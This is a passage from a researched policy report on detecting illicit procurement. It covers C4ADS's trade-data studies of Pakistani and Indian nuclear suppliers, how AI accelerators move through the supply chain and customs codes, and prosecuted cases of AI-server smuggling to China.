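Suppose a court case in the same hypothetical country reveals the name of one front company. It received 200 shipments, including four of the ten for the weapons programme. If an analyst runs the same screen on only those 200, it will flag about four real shipments and two innocent ones. Most of the flags are correct because weapons shipments make up 2 percent of this group, compared with 0.001 percent of all imports. The analyst could also read all 200 records. The other six weapons shipments went to different companies, which the analyst can look for among the other customers of the front company's suppliers.

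The Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS), an American research nonprofit, has used this approach several times. Godsey and Lincy describe its 2016 study of North Korea with the Asan Institute for Policy Studies. The researchers started with ships that the UN and the news service NK News had already identified, and used ownership records to trace a network of 562 ships, people and companies. This led them to a Chinese conglomerate, Liaoning Hongxiang. Shipment records showed that the conglomerate had sent North Korea at least two large consignments of aluminium oxide, which can protect centrifuges from corrosion. The US government later sanctioned and indicted its head, Ma Xiaohong.

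C4ADS applied the method to Pakistan on a larger scale. Margolin (2020), in *Trick of the Trade*, describes four steps:

1. The researchers took 55 Pakistani entities known to have bought for nuclear facilities outside IAEA inspection, mainly from American and Japanese government lists.
2. They searched more than four million Pakistani shipment records and found 955 foreign companies that had supplied at least one of the 55.
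3. They added everyone else in Pakistan who had bought from those suppliers. The resulting network had 3,080 companies and other entities, linked by 35,872 shipments.
4. They picked out 33 "central" suppliers that had sold to two or more of the 55, and examined their other Pakistani customers. They judged 46 of these to be at high risk of buying for the nuclear programme, although no government had listed them.

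The third step, which required the first 55 names, reduced the records to less than 1 percent of the original four million before anyone had to judge what the goods were for.

One third of the central suppliers were in known transshipment hubs: 18 percent in Hong Kong, 9 percent in the United Arab Emirates and 6 percent in Singapore. Another 34 percent were in mainland China. Companies in Hong Kong sent only about 1.5 percent of the shipments to the known and high-risk buyers, but a small group of central suppliers sent 73 percent of the Hong Kong shipments. Margolin concludes that Pakistan's nuclear buyers tend to buy through such hubs, and that Pakistani entities appear to control some of the suppliers there.

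The conclusion is plausible and fits what Khan's network did in Dubai. But China and the Emirates are also among the main sources of Pakistan's ordinary imports, so the percentages would be more useful if compared with those for Pakistani companies with no nuclear links. The numbers are also small, since 6 percent of 33 suppliers is two companies.

One of the central suppliers was Sunton Tech, an electronics seller in Hong Kong that no government had listed. According to the shipment records, it had supplied at least seven Pakistani companies on the US Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need special licences to receive American goods. It had also sent at least ten shipments to Innovative Equipment, one of the 46 high-risk buyers. Innovative Equipment shared an address with an organisation that, according to a 1993 German court verdict, had bought equipment for Khan's laboratory.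 None of these facts proves much alone, but together they would justify an official inquiry.

The cargo descriptions were too vague to show whether the goods were controlled, and export licences are not public. C4ADS therefore describes the companies as risks and does not accuse them of breaking the law.

Few Indian buyers are on government lists, so C4ADS started with public tenders, in which Indian nuclear organisations advertise for goods and services or record who won a contract. It collected more than 40,000 tenders and identified 222 companies that had worked for at least one of seven nuclear facilities outside IAEA inspection, including 86 that had worked for two or more. These names came from the tenders, not from trade data. Margolin notes that the companies' work was not necessarily illicit, particularly since the Nuclear Suppliers Group has exempted India from some of its restrictions.

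Trade data showed that the 86 contractors received 124,089 shipments from abroad between January 2017 and July 2019, about 92 percent of them from countries in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Some 8 percent of the trade was under HS codes that correspond to controlled goods. If that is a share of shipments, it comes to nearly 10,000, and C4ADS did not have time to review them individually. Even with the companies' names known, filtering by HS code left about as many records as in the hypothetical example.

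A contractor's imports may also have little to do with its nuclear work. Seven companies had contracts worth $1.5 million with the Rare Materials Plant, which enriches uranium with centrifuges, but their imports were worth $51 million. Most of the goods must have been for other customers. Tenders can help narrow down which imports were for nuclear work. One company imported graphite gaskets from China in nine shipments in 2018, and it had also won orders for graphite-filled gaskets for reactors outside IAEA inspection. The match gives the supplier a reason to ask whether its gaskets went to the reactors, but it does not prove that they did.

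### Can machine learning find companies that nobody has listed?

C4ADS then spent two years testing automated methods with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, another American nonprofit. *Signals in the Noise* (Arterburn, Dumbacher and Stoutland, 2021) reports that screening shipments by the product codes for controlled goods was of little use for finding new suspects, because the codes were too broad. Two machine-learning models, which did different jobs, gave better results.

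The first model searched the records for companies that were already on the lists but appeared under different spellings. It compared addresses, goods and trading partners as well as names, and found about 12,000 shipments that an ordinary name search had missed. It flagged 46 of the 6,179 new records in one weekly batch. Analysts reviewed those 46 in about an hour and found two false positives.

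This result is far better than the one in the hypothetical example, but the task was easier. The model was recognising known companies, and Arterburn and colleagues say it does not find new ones well. The review was also quick because analysts mainly had to decide whether two names belonged to the same company. Reviewing 10,000 flags at their rate of 46 an hour would take about 220 hours, and finding out what a valve is for takes much longer than comparing names.

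The second model was an autoencoder, which compresses each record and tries to reconstruct it. It reconstructs unfamiliar patterns less accurately than familiar ones, so a large error marks a record as unusual. The engineers trained it on Pakistani trade records after removing shipments by companies linked to weapons programmes, then ran it on all the records. The model is useful only if undiscovered front companies trade more like the excluded companies than like everyone else. It gave analysts 50 new leads from 4.3 million rows.

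One lead was a company about 30 minutes from a laboratory and enrichment plant. It had imported lathes, valves, ball bearings and measuring devices, but the researchers found no trace of its business online or in company registers. The earlier method had missed it because it had no recorded trade with companies already linked to weapons programmes. The US government later took action against two of its foreign suppliers. This is the closest either C4ADS study came to finding a suspect from trade patterns alone. The engineers still needed a list of known companies to train the model, and the analysts knew where the enrichment plant was.

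The "normal" training data still included undiscovered front companies, so the model learned to treat some of their trade as ordinary. The model was also not trained on the known companies' shipments, so its error on them would tend to be large whatever they contained. A large error on those shipments is therefore weak evidence that the model had learned to recognise nuclear purchasing.

The best outside check is the US Commerce Department's Entity List. During the project, the department added at least ten companies that C4ADS had identified, including six from the Pakistan study and four that the autoencoder had picked out. American officials can use secret intelligence, so these listings are some evidence that C4ADS was right. But the officials may have read C4ADS's work or used the same trade records, and they can list a company for helping a missile programme or for other security reasons.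 The six companies were 13 percent of the 46 in the Pakistan study. The other 40 may be innocent, or the government may not have acted against them yet. Arterburn and colleagues do not say how many companies the department listed that their methods had missed, so nobody can calculate a catch rate like the 90 percent in the hypothetical example.

A stricter test would use records from before a programme became public, such as Libya's purchases in 2001, and leave out every name that investigators learned later. Neither C4ADS study did this. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and governments had been listing its buyers for two decades. Margolin acknowledges that an unknown programme would probably be much harder to detect. An analyst might still find a programme that used another country's suppliers, as Iran, Libya and North Korea did when they bought from Khan. If the programme used new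 suppliers, the analyst would have no name to start from and would have to screen the million shipments.

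## What trail does an AI accelerator leave from factory to data centre?

One Taiwanese manufacturer makes most AI accelerators, and each has a serial number, so an investigator has an obvious place to start. Tracing gets harder once servers pass through distributors and resellers. Until November 2026, most sales to Malaysia and Singapore also needed no American licence, so the US government had no licence files for them naming the intended recipients.

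### From the chip factory to the server rack

Nvidia, the leading designer of accelerators, has other companies make them. Its main supplier is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). As of 2023, TSMC made over 90 percent of the world's advanced semiconductors, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* by the American think tank CSIS. TSMC prints many copies of a chip on a silicon wafer and cuts them apart. TSMC or a specialist firm then mounts each chip beside stacks of fast memory, a step called packaging, and tests the result. TSMC can normally trace a chip to its production batch and knows which designer ordered it, but has little reason to know who will use it.

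The name on the order can be false even at this stage. CSIS reports that Huawei, the Chinese technology company, allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. In January 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published extra due diligence procedures for chip factories and packaging firms in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*.

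Contract manufacturers mount the packaged chip on a module or card, which gets its own serial number. Eight H100 modules usually share one circuit board. A server maker such as Dell or Supermicro puts this board into a case with ordinary processors, memory and power supplies, and gives the finished server another serial number. It normally keeps a list of the parts inside so that it can handle warranty claims. Together, Nvidia and the server maker could then match an accelerator to a server, and the server to its first buyer.

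How much they know after that depends on how the server maker sells the server. A large cloud company often buys directly and takes delivery at its own data centre. A smaller customer usually buys through a distributor and perhaps one or two resellers. Distributors and resellers may put the server's serial number on their invoices, but they have less reason to list the eight accelerators inside. Each company knows the address it shipped to, so the server maker may not know where the server went after the distributor's warehouse.

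Grunewald and Fist (2025) write in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that American chip firms often do not know where their chips end up. They think most smuggling happens after distributors sell the chips, when the firms' own checks on customers no longer help much. Because no such duty existed, they proposed that anyone who moves or sells more than 100 controlled computers abroad be required to notify BIS within a month. The American export declaration does not fill this gap either, because it has no field for a server's serial number.

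Data centre staff enter the servers in an inventory and can read the accelerators' serial numbers with Nvidia's management software. The operator then has the best record of where each accelerator is, but others see it only if the operator shares it, makes a warranty claim or allows an inspection.

Nvidia inspects some sites. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes a press report about an order for 2,400 H100s, reportedly for a customer in China, that was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff to check the installation. An inspection shows where a server is only on the day of the visit, and Grunewald and Fist consider manual checks easy to fool.

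Nvidia's published accounts don't show where its hardware went. According to Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025*, the company reports revenue by the customer's billing address. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear* noted in mid-2025 that Singapore accounted for nearly 18 percent of Nvidia's sales although it had few end users. Smuggling could explain some of those sales, but so could multinationals that pay through a Singapore office and have the servers delivered elsewhere.

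The large number of accelerators in use makes each one harder to track. Epoch AI counts computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match a group of chips in speed. It estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were about 3 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, implying a total of around 22 million. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, puts roughly 75 percent of the world's AI computing power in the United States. A shipment of a few thousand accelerators to Malaysia is therefore tiny compared with world supply but could still be enough for a serious AI project.

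### Which customs codes cover accelerators?

An accelerator can travel under several HS codes on its way to a data centre, depending on what it is attached to.

| Form of the good | Usual HS code | What else shares the code |
|---|---|---|
| Packaged chip without a board | 8542.31, processors and controllers | Chips for phones, cars and household appliances |
| Accelerator card or module | 8473.30, computer parts | Consumer graphics hardware, cryptocurrency-mining boards and many other parts |
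| Some add-on units | 8471.80, other computer units | Adapters and control units |
| Complete AI server or rack | 8471.50, processing units | Ordinary servers and very small computers |

American customs rulings show how broad the server code is. U.S. Customs and Border Protection classified Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 accelerators, under 8471.50.0150 in *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility* (2026). It put hand-sized BeagleBone single-board computers under the same ten-digit code in *The tariff classification of single board computers from China* (2023), and a small desktop motherboard in *The tariff classification of a motherboard from China* (2026).

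Even an accurate product name may not be enough to identify an AI server. *The tariff classification of a data processing server from Poland* (2026) also places the Dell PowerEdge R7625 under this code. The server is an ordinary database server that can hold up to six graphics processors, so a customs officer would need the exact configuration to know whether it contained any accelerators.

The code for computer parts covers an equally mixed set of goods. U.S. Customs and Border Protection classified an external graphics unit under it in *The tariff classification of an External Graphics Processing Unit from Taiwan* (2025). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Cryptocurrency Mining Chips Not Excluded from China Tariffs, CIT Rules* reports that the US trade court did the same with cryptocurrency mining boards, each built around a graphics processor.

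Customs codes alone could not identify the few AI chips that the US government wanted to tax in January 2026. The tariff applies to goods under codes 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30 only if they contain a chip within certain performance limits. One set of limits, according to EY (2026), is a total processing performance between 14,000 and 17,500 and a memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, falls within these limits. Importers need to know a chip's specification to fill in the form correctly, and outsiders who have only trade totals cannot work out which goods the tariff covers.

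Another problem is that the code changes along the route. If a factory in Malaysia imports accelerator modules, builds them into servers and exports the servers, its imports appear under 8473.30 and its exports under 8471.50. An analyst who looked only at the parts code would see modules arrive and never leave, while one who added the two codes together would count the same accelerators twice.

Records of single shipments can be much clearer. C4ADS, which had earlier traced Pakistan's suppliers, worked with The New York Times and found a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers from Taiwan that were marked as containing restricted Nvidia chips. This kind of search works best when sellers do not hide what they are shipping.

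A public data site that reproduces U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Request to reconsider NY N304480* (2022) lists American imports of about $20.3 billion a month under the server code, 8471.50.01, based on government data compiled in April 2026. AI servers probably make up much of that, but the total does not show how much.

### Where did an accelerator need an American licence?

American export law covers many chips that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS can require a licence for goods made abroad with American technology, so a server sent from Taiwan to China may need a licence. The table shows how the requirements for the most powerful accelerators changed and affected an ordinary Malaysian or Singaporean buyer without a Chinese parent company.

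| Date | Destinations and buyers that needed a licence | Ordinary buyer in Malaysia or Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | China, including Hong Kong; Macau followed in January 2023 | No licence |
| November 2023 | 43 countries, including Vietnam, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates; also companies anywhere with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo | No licence |
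| January 2025 | BIS published a worldwide requirement, the AI Diffusion Rule, with compliance due on 15 May, but dropped it that month | No licence in practice |
| January 2026 | China still needed a licence, but BIS began to consider H200 applications case by case | No licence |
| 19 November 2026 | Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil joined the list | Licence needed, except for certain US-related parties |

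BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes the original rule of 7 October 2022 and made the changes that took effect the following month. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* gives the 43-country count. BIS extended the controls so far beyond China because it had seen Chinese organisations use third countries to obtain restricted goods, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) covers the changes of November 2026.

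For three years after November 2023, a reseller could therefore send H100 servers from Taiwan to an ordinary company in Malaysia without asking the American government for permission. The cargo did not pass through an American port, so nobody filed an American export declaration either. The main government records of the journey were the Taiwanese export declaration and the Malaysian import declaration. If American officials became suspicious, they had to ask those governments or the companies for the documents.

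A Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company needed a licence, but for a time the rule was unclear. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the requirement to another part of the regulations, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains. When BIS stopped enforcing that rule, some sellers could argue that the requirement no longer applied. BIS rejected this reading on 31 May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Sales in the preceding year may lack a licence record even though BIS considers that they needed a licence.

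The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments* reports that since July 2025, anyone moving high-performance American AI chips through Malaysia, including in transit, has needed a permit. These permit records could help Malaysian officials separate declared re-exports from servers that stay, but a smuggler who labels a server as something else would not apply for a permit.

### The licensed sale of H200s to China

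China could legally buy some Nvidia chips throughout this period. Nvidia designed a weaker model, the H20, to stay below the limits. According to Epoch AI, China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the US government imposed a licence requirement in April 2025. The US government lifted the restrictions in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip.

In December 2025 President Donald Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the faster H200 if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. BIS put the licensing part into effect on 15 January 2026 with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Its default had been to refuse licences for these sales. It now reviews applications case by case if the chips are commercially available in the United States and other requirements are met.

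The government collects its 25 percent through the tariff described above, which importers pay when the chips enter the United States. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* concludes that the easier licensing terms appear to depend on this tariff. A licensed H200 would therefore travel from Taiwan to the United States and then to China, leaving an American import declaration, a tariff payment, a licence that names the recipient, and an American export declaration. US officials would have a fuller record of that sale than of an H100 server sold to a reseller in Malaysia, although they most wanted to control sales to China.

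The amount of licensed trade is uncertain. Nvidia's suppliers had made 250,000 H200s for China by early 2026, according to the Institute for Progress. But the newsletter AI Central reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed in April that Nvidia had recorded no revenue from selling them there. It also reports that Beijing was steering buyers towards Chinese suppliers. In November The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) reported that Washington had allowed limited shipments under licence. As with Iraq's purchases in the 1980s, some of the licensed chips may not have been delivered.

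### How many accelerators did Taiwan send to Malaysia?

According to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia*, Taiwan exported $1,873.89 million of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $401.92 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023. Exports of computer parts, which would include loose accelerator cards, were only $60.83 million.

The trade statistics give no number of accelerators, so an analyst has to assume what the money bought. An American smuggling indictment prices 27 servers with H100s at about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. If every dollar went on such servers, with eight accelerators in each, the calculation is:

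$1,873.89 million ÷ $281,000 ≈ 6,669 servers

6,669 servers × 8 ≈ 53,350 accelerators

That is about 6,700 servers and 53,000 accelerators in one month. The price works out at about $35,000 per accelerator, including a share of the rest of the server. Epoch AI cites another case with a similar price. Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia, imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware containing at least 136,000 accelerators, or about $34,000 each.

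The next table repeats the calculation for other products. The prices of the rack, the ordinary server and the laptop are illustrative assumptions.

| What the $1,873.89 million bought | Price | Number of machines | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only servers with eight H100s | $281,000 | 6,700 | 53,000 |
| Half H100 servers by value, half ordinary computers | $281,000 for each H100 server | 3,300 H100 servers | 27,000 |
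| Hardware at Megaspeed's average price | $34,000 per accelerator | Depends on the models | 55,000 |
| Only racks with 72 accelerators | $3.5 million | 535 | 39,000 |
| Only ordinary servers | $10,000 | 187,000 | 0 |
| Only laptops | $800 | 2.3 million | 0 |

Laptops are a poor explanation for the increase, because Malaysia would have had to import one for every 15 inhabitants in a single month, in a trade worth $3.4 million two years earlier. Ordinary servers could explain more of it, since a new data centre needs many of them for storage and other routine work. Still, the size and speed of the increase make it likely that AI servers accounted for much of the value. If they accounted for nearly all of it, a reasonable estimate is 39,000 to 55,000 accelerators. The estimate would be lower if ordinary equipment made up a larger share.

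Taiwan's exporters declare the value of goods when they leave Taiwan, before a Chinese broker adds a profit, so dividing that value by the price smugglers charge in China would undercount the accelerators. The 2,400 H100s in the order that Nvidia inspected cost $120 million, or $50,000 each, and dividing by that price would give only about 37,000 accelerators.

The number of accelerators also doesn't reliably indicate computing power. Epoch AI treats a batch of 50,000 Nvidia chips, about 80 percent of them the newer B200, as equal to about 111,000 H100s. If Taiwan had sent 55,000 accelerators in the same mix, they would have equalled roughly 120,000 H100s. Someone who assumed the whole shipment was H100s would have been nearly right about the number of chips but missed more than half of their computing power.

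The trade figures need careful interpretation. Tom's Hardware could get figures from Taiwan's public database only for the broad heading 8471, which covers laptops and tablets as well as servers. Lennart Heim, the researcher who drew attention to the increase, referred in the post that the article reproduces to the narrower group 8471.8, which would not normally include complete servers.

The outlet's later article calls the whole trade "GPUs" (graphics processors used as accelerators) and values it at $1.12 billion in January 2025, $627 million in February, $1.96 billion in March and $2.74 billion in April. It reports that the March figure was about 3,400 percent higher than in March 2023, which would make the 2023 figure roughly $56 million instead of $3.4 million. The two articles probably used different groups of codes or different versions of the data, so an analyst should not combine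 their figures into one series.

### Why the total cannot show what happened next

Suppose Taiwan did send 53,000 accelerators to Malaysia in March. Taiwan's statistics would record the same value whether all of them went into Malaysian data centres or half left for China a week later. Comparing those statistics with Malaysia's import figures would not show which had happened, because the servers could enter Malaysia properly, appear in both countries' statistics and then leave.

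Heavy local demand was likely, since CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes Malaysia as on track to become the world's third-largest data centre country by 2026. Heim suggested that the increase might be a rush to buy before the worldwide licence requirement, which was due to apply from 15 May 2025. Alternatively, he suggested, companies might be processing the goods in Malaysia before sending them elsewhere, which can be legal.

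But a smuggler would have had the same reason to hurry, and Malaysia's data centre boom would have made large orders look normal. According to Tom's Hardware, the increase began in December 2023, shortly after the United States tightened its controls on sales to China. That timing is consistent with smuggling, but also with Chinese companies renting accelerators in Malaysia because they could no longer import them. Press reports cited in the same article describe Chinese clients as the main customers of Malaysian cloud data centres.

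Malaysian export statistics could show servers that leave the country under the correct customs code. But the figures would combine re-exports with servers assembled in Malaysia, and would omit disguised cargo. Chinese sellers have told reporters that they relabel shipments as tea or toys, according to Grunewald and Fist. To find out whether a particular server stayed in Malaysia, an investigator would need its serial number and either the operator's inventory or a visit to the data centre.

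## How were the known chip-smuggling operations discovered?

Authorities in four countries have published details of eight suspected operations to smuggle AI servers or accelerators, most of them to China. Customs officers found or stopped cargo in two cases, and an anonymous informant prompted the investigation in a third. In the other five, the authorities have not said what first made them suspicious. None of the published accounts describes an investigation that began with a search of trade data.

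Much of the evidence consists of allegations. American indictments and criminal complaints describe what investigators believe happened, and prosecutors choose how much to reveal. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counted 14 defendants in five American prosecutions at the start of December 2026. By then, the cases had produced some guilty pleas and judgments, and one ruling that excluded key evidence.

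### Cargo that customs officers stopped

On 5 June 2026, Malaysian customs officers inspected a shipment in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's main airport and found 72 servers containing advanced AI chips. The paperwork described the servers as computer parts. The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) puts their value at 52.9 million ringgit, or about $13 million, including duties and taxes. The servers had arrived by air from one Asian country and were due to leave for another. Customs believes that a syndicate was using Malaysia to get around restrictions on shipping them directly, but it has not named the syndicate, the chipmaker or either country.

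The false description was close to the truth, since loose accelerator cards belong under the customs code for computer parts. An officer who read only the declaration would have had little reason to object. The announcement does not explain why officers chose this consignment. They may have received a tip, picked it at random or noticed something odd in the papers, and the discovery would count as a success for trade records only in the last case.

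According to the Taipei Times (2026), Taiwanese customs officers noticed irregularities in a shipment of 56 servers bound for a company in Japan and stopped it. The shipment was part of an order of 130 Supermicro servers with Nvidia's B300 accelerators. Prosecutors say the other 74 had already reached China. PBS's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* reports that 50 of these went through Indonesia, 16 went directly, and eight went through Japan and Hong Kong. On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung charged eight people with breach of trust and forgery over the 130 servers, and a ninth over money allegedly taken from a distributor.

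The alleged scheme first had to pass the sellers' checks. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) explains that a buyer of these servers had to be on Nvidia's list of approved customers, name the end user and promise not to resell. For orders of more than eight servers, staff from Nvidia and Supermicro also had to visit the site. The buyer, Flying Tiger Technology, said it would install all 130 servers in a rented data centre in Taiwan. Prosecutors allege that the defendants knew the centre had too little electricity and bandwidth for them. A manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office allegedly asked the company to approve the order anyway, claiming the verification was complete.

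If so, the end-user statement and the site check both failed before any server moved. An independent check of the building's power supply might have shown that the claim was false, because 130 servers would need about 1.8 megawatts before cooling, assuming each draws about 14 kilowatts.

The defendants allegedly planned the exports in July 2025, and the authorities detained three suspects in May 2026. Prosecutors said then that more than ten servers, each worth about $312,500, had been sent to Hong Kong, according to Focus Taiwan's *Three detained over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips to Hong Kong*. Three months later, prosecutors put the number at 74. At the same price, those servers would be worth about $23 million and the full order about $41 million.

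The customs stop is the earliest discovery in these accounts, but none of them gives its date or describes the irregularities. The suspects allegedly gave a false name for the goods and a false destination on an export declaration, so the officers may have noticed that the papers did not match the cargo. Supermicro says its cooperation led to the arrests of two former employees, which could refer to help it gave after the customs stop or to an earlier warning.

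### A tip in Singapore and a warehouse in New Jersey

Police in Singapore acted on an anonymous tip, which is the most clearly reported first clue in the known cases. *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (Gao and Hawkins, 2025) reports that by 3 March 2025 officers had arrested several people on suspicion of misleading suppliers about who would use the servers they supplied. The servers, made by Dell and Supermicro, went from Singapore to Malaysia. The law minister, K Shanmugam, said they might contain Nvidia chips, but he did not know whether the servers had stayed in Malaysia. Singapore asked Malaysia and the United States for more information.

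Singapore could therefore confirm the first part of the servers' journey but needed other governments' help to trace the rest. Its investigation concerned fraud against the suppliers, so the police could pursue it without first proving that the servers had reached China. Gao and Hawkins don't give the shipment's value or departure date.

American investigators have revealed much more about a warehouse in New Jersey, in a case that belongs to a group of Houston prosecutions called Operation Gatekeeper. The Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* summarises the prosecutions. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 accelerators. Prosecutors also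 say that Hsu and Hao Global received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China.

Hao Global was inactive from 2014 until it began buying chips in October 2024, according to Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. The article also reports that Commerce Department agents stopped 32 chips in Atlanta on 24 February 2025. Whatever drew the agents to those chips may have been the first clue, but the Justice Department does not explain in its summary how the investigation began.

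According to *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a Commerce agent's sworn affidavit against another suspect, agents interviewed a representative of an American logistics company on 10 May that year. The company stored and repacked goods for a Chinese logistics company. The representative told the agents that 14 pallets were waiting in New Jersey and 26 more were on the way. The orders gave only the pallets' number, weight and dimensions, so the American company's paperwork did not show what was inside. But the representative had seen visiting "engineers" test the goods, and had photographed an open box of Nvidia products.

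Two days later an undercover agent watched two of these engineers cover the Nvidia labels with labels for "SANDKYAN", apparently an invented brand. Agents removed the goods the next day. They also searched export declarations filed by the New York shipping company that normally received such pallets. Since 12 March the company had been declaring "adapter" goods bound for an air freight facility near Toronto's airport. It had declared that no licence was needed and left the control number field blank.

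The shipping company's other papers included a March bill of lading covering three pallets of "adapter groups" for a Hong Kong logistics company. The American seller named in the export filings had an address in a Colorado co-working space, where nobody had heard of the seller.

The alleged smugglers provided the best inventory of the goods. They thought the undercover agent had stolen the goods and offered him $1 million to return them. Before paying, they sent six people to check that everything was there, with a list that included 91 H200 baseboards, which hold eight accelerators each, and 43 A100 modules. The payment went into an account the government had set up, and agents kept the goods, worth about $30.3 million. Prosecutors charged Benlin Yuan with helping to organise the inspection and Fanyue Gong with directing the relabelling. The charges against both were unproven when the Justice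 Department announced them.

Fox does not say how the agents found the logistics company. They could plausibly have used shipping records, because accelerators that Hsu's company bought had gone to the logistics company's New York warehouse in March. If the agents followed that delivery, they used trade records to get from one suspect to the next, much as C4ADS did with Pakistan's suppliers.

### Dummy servers and company audits

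The largest case by value involves Supermicro co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, the general manager of its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a Southeast Asian business, which the indictment calls Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Many allegedly went from American assembly lines to Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes for China.

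The $2.5 billion is the value of everything Company-1 bought. Prosecutors valued the diverted goods only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China. The total diverted over the two years could be much higher, but it is not necessarily the full $2.5 billion.

Supermicro's compliance team put shipments to Company-1 on hold and began audits as its orders grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made Company-1 appear to have enough data centre space. Nvidia may have added to the pressure for audits. Gao and Hawkins cite a December 2024 report that Nvidia had asked Supermicro and Dell to check whether customers in Southeast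 Asia still had their servers.

In August 2025 Supermicro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at Company-1's storage sites. Prosecutors allege that the inspectors were shown thousands of dummies, non-working copies of servers that had already gone to China. If so, even an accurate count would have given false reassurance.

It also seems to have covered only part of what Company-1 bought. At $281,000 each, the H100 server price used in the Malaysian estimate above, 2,107 servers would be worth about $590 million, less than a quarter of $2.5 billion. Newer models cost more, and Company-1 may have bought some servers after August, so the true share was probably higher. Still, an auditor would have needed to match the count against every invoice to know how many servers were missing.

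Some of the dummies appeared again when the Commerce Department inspected the purchases in December. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing the dummies, allegedly using a hair dryer to loosen and move labels and serial-number stickers. EconoTimes dates the recording to 18 December, the day before the inspection. Sun then allegedly answered officials' questions while posing as an assistant at a law firm representing the buyer.

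The serial number check failed here because the number was on a sticker, which could be put on a dummy server. An inspector who asked to see some of the servers switched on would have been much more likely to notice the fraud, because a dummy could not run the Nvidia software that reads the accelerators' own serial numbers. But the servers were supposedly boxed in a warehouse, which gave the buyer an excuse not to run them.

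The authorities have not disclosed what led them to Company-1. Supermicro's holds are the earliest known warning, but the published accounts do not show whether the company reported its concerns before the December inspection. Prosecutors filed the indictment on 17 March 2026 and unsealed it two days later.

Sun later pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. EconoTimes dates his plea agreement to 12 November 2026. He may have entered the plea earlier, because Liaw's trial was still expected to open on 2 November when Tom's Hardware published *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. The agreement requires Sun to provide information and testimony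 if prosecutors ask, and he is due to be sentenced in September 2027.

His plea establishes his own guilt but not that of the other two. Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026), and is due in court in May 2027. Chang remains at large. Supermicro is not a defendant and says the accused deceived it.

A seller's checks worked better in an earlier case, now before a court in Georgia. Prosecutors accuse Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English of trying to buy servers for China in the names of Thai companies. According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese national and two U.S. citizens charged with conspiring to smuggle*, English allegedly ordered 750 servers from a Californian company for about $170 million in October 2023, and 600 of them contained a controlled chip. Gerut (2026)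 reports in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* that one company's compliance controls stopped the purchase and that a second order, for 500 servers, also failed.

Prosecutors charged the three men in March 2026, more than two years after the first order. Much of their published evidence comes from phone messages, including one in which Zheng allegedly told Kelly not to mention China. In the Iraq case, the capacitor seller warned US customs, which led to a sting. Gerut does not say whether the server seller alerted the authorities, so its refusal may have prevented a sale without starting the investigation.

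### Cases without a known first clue

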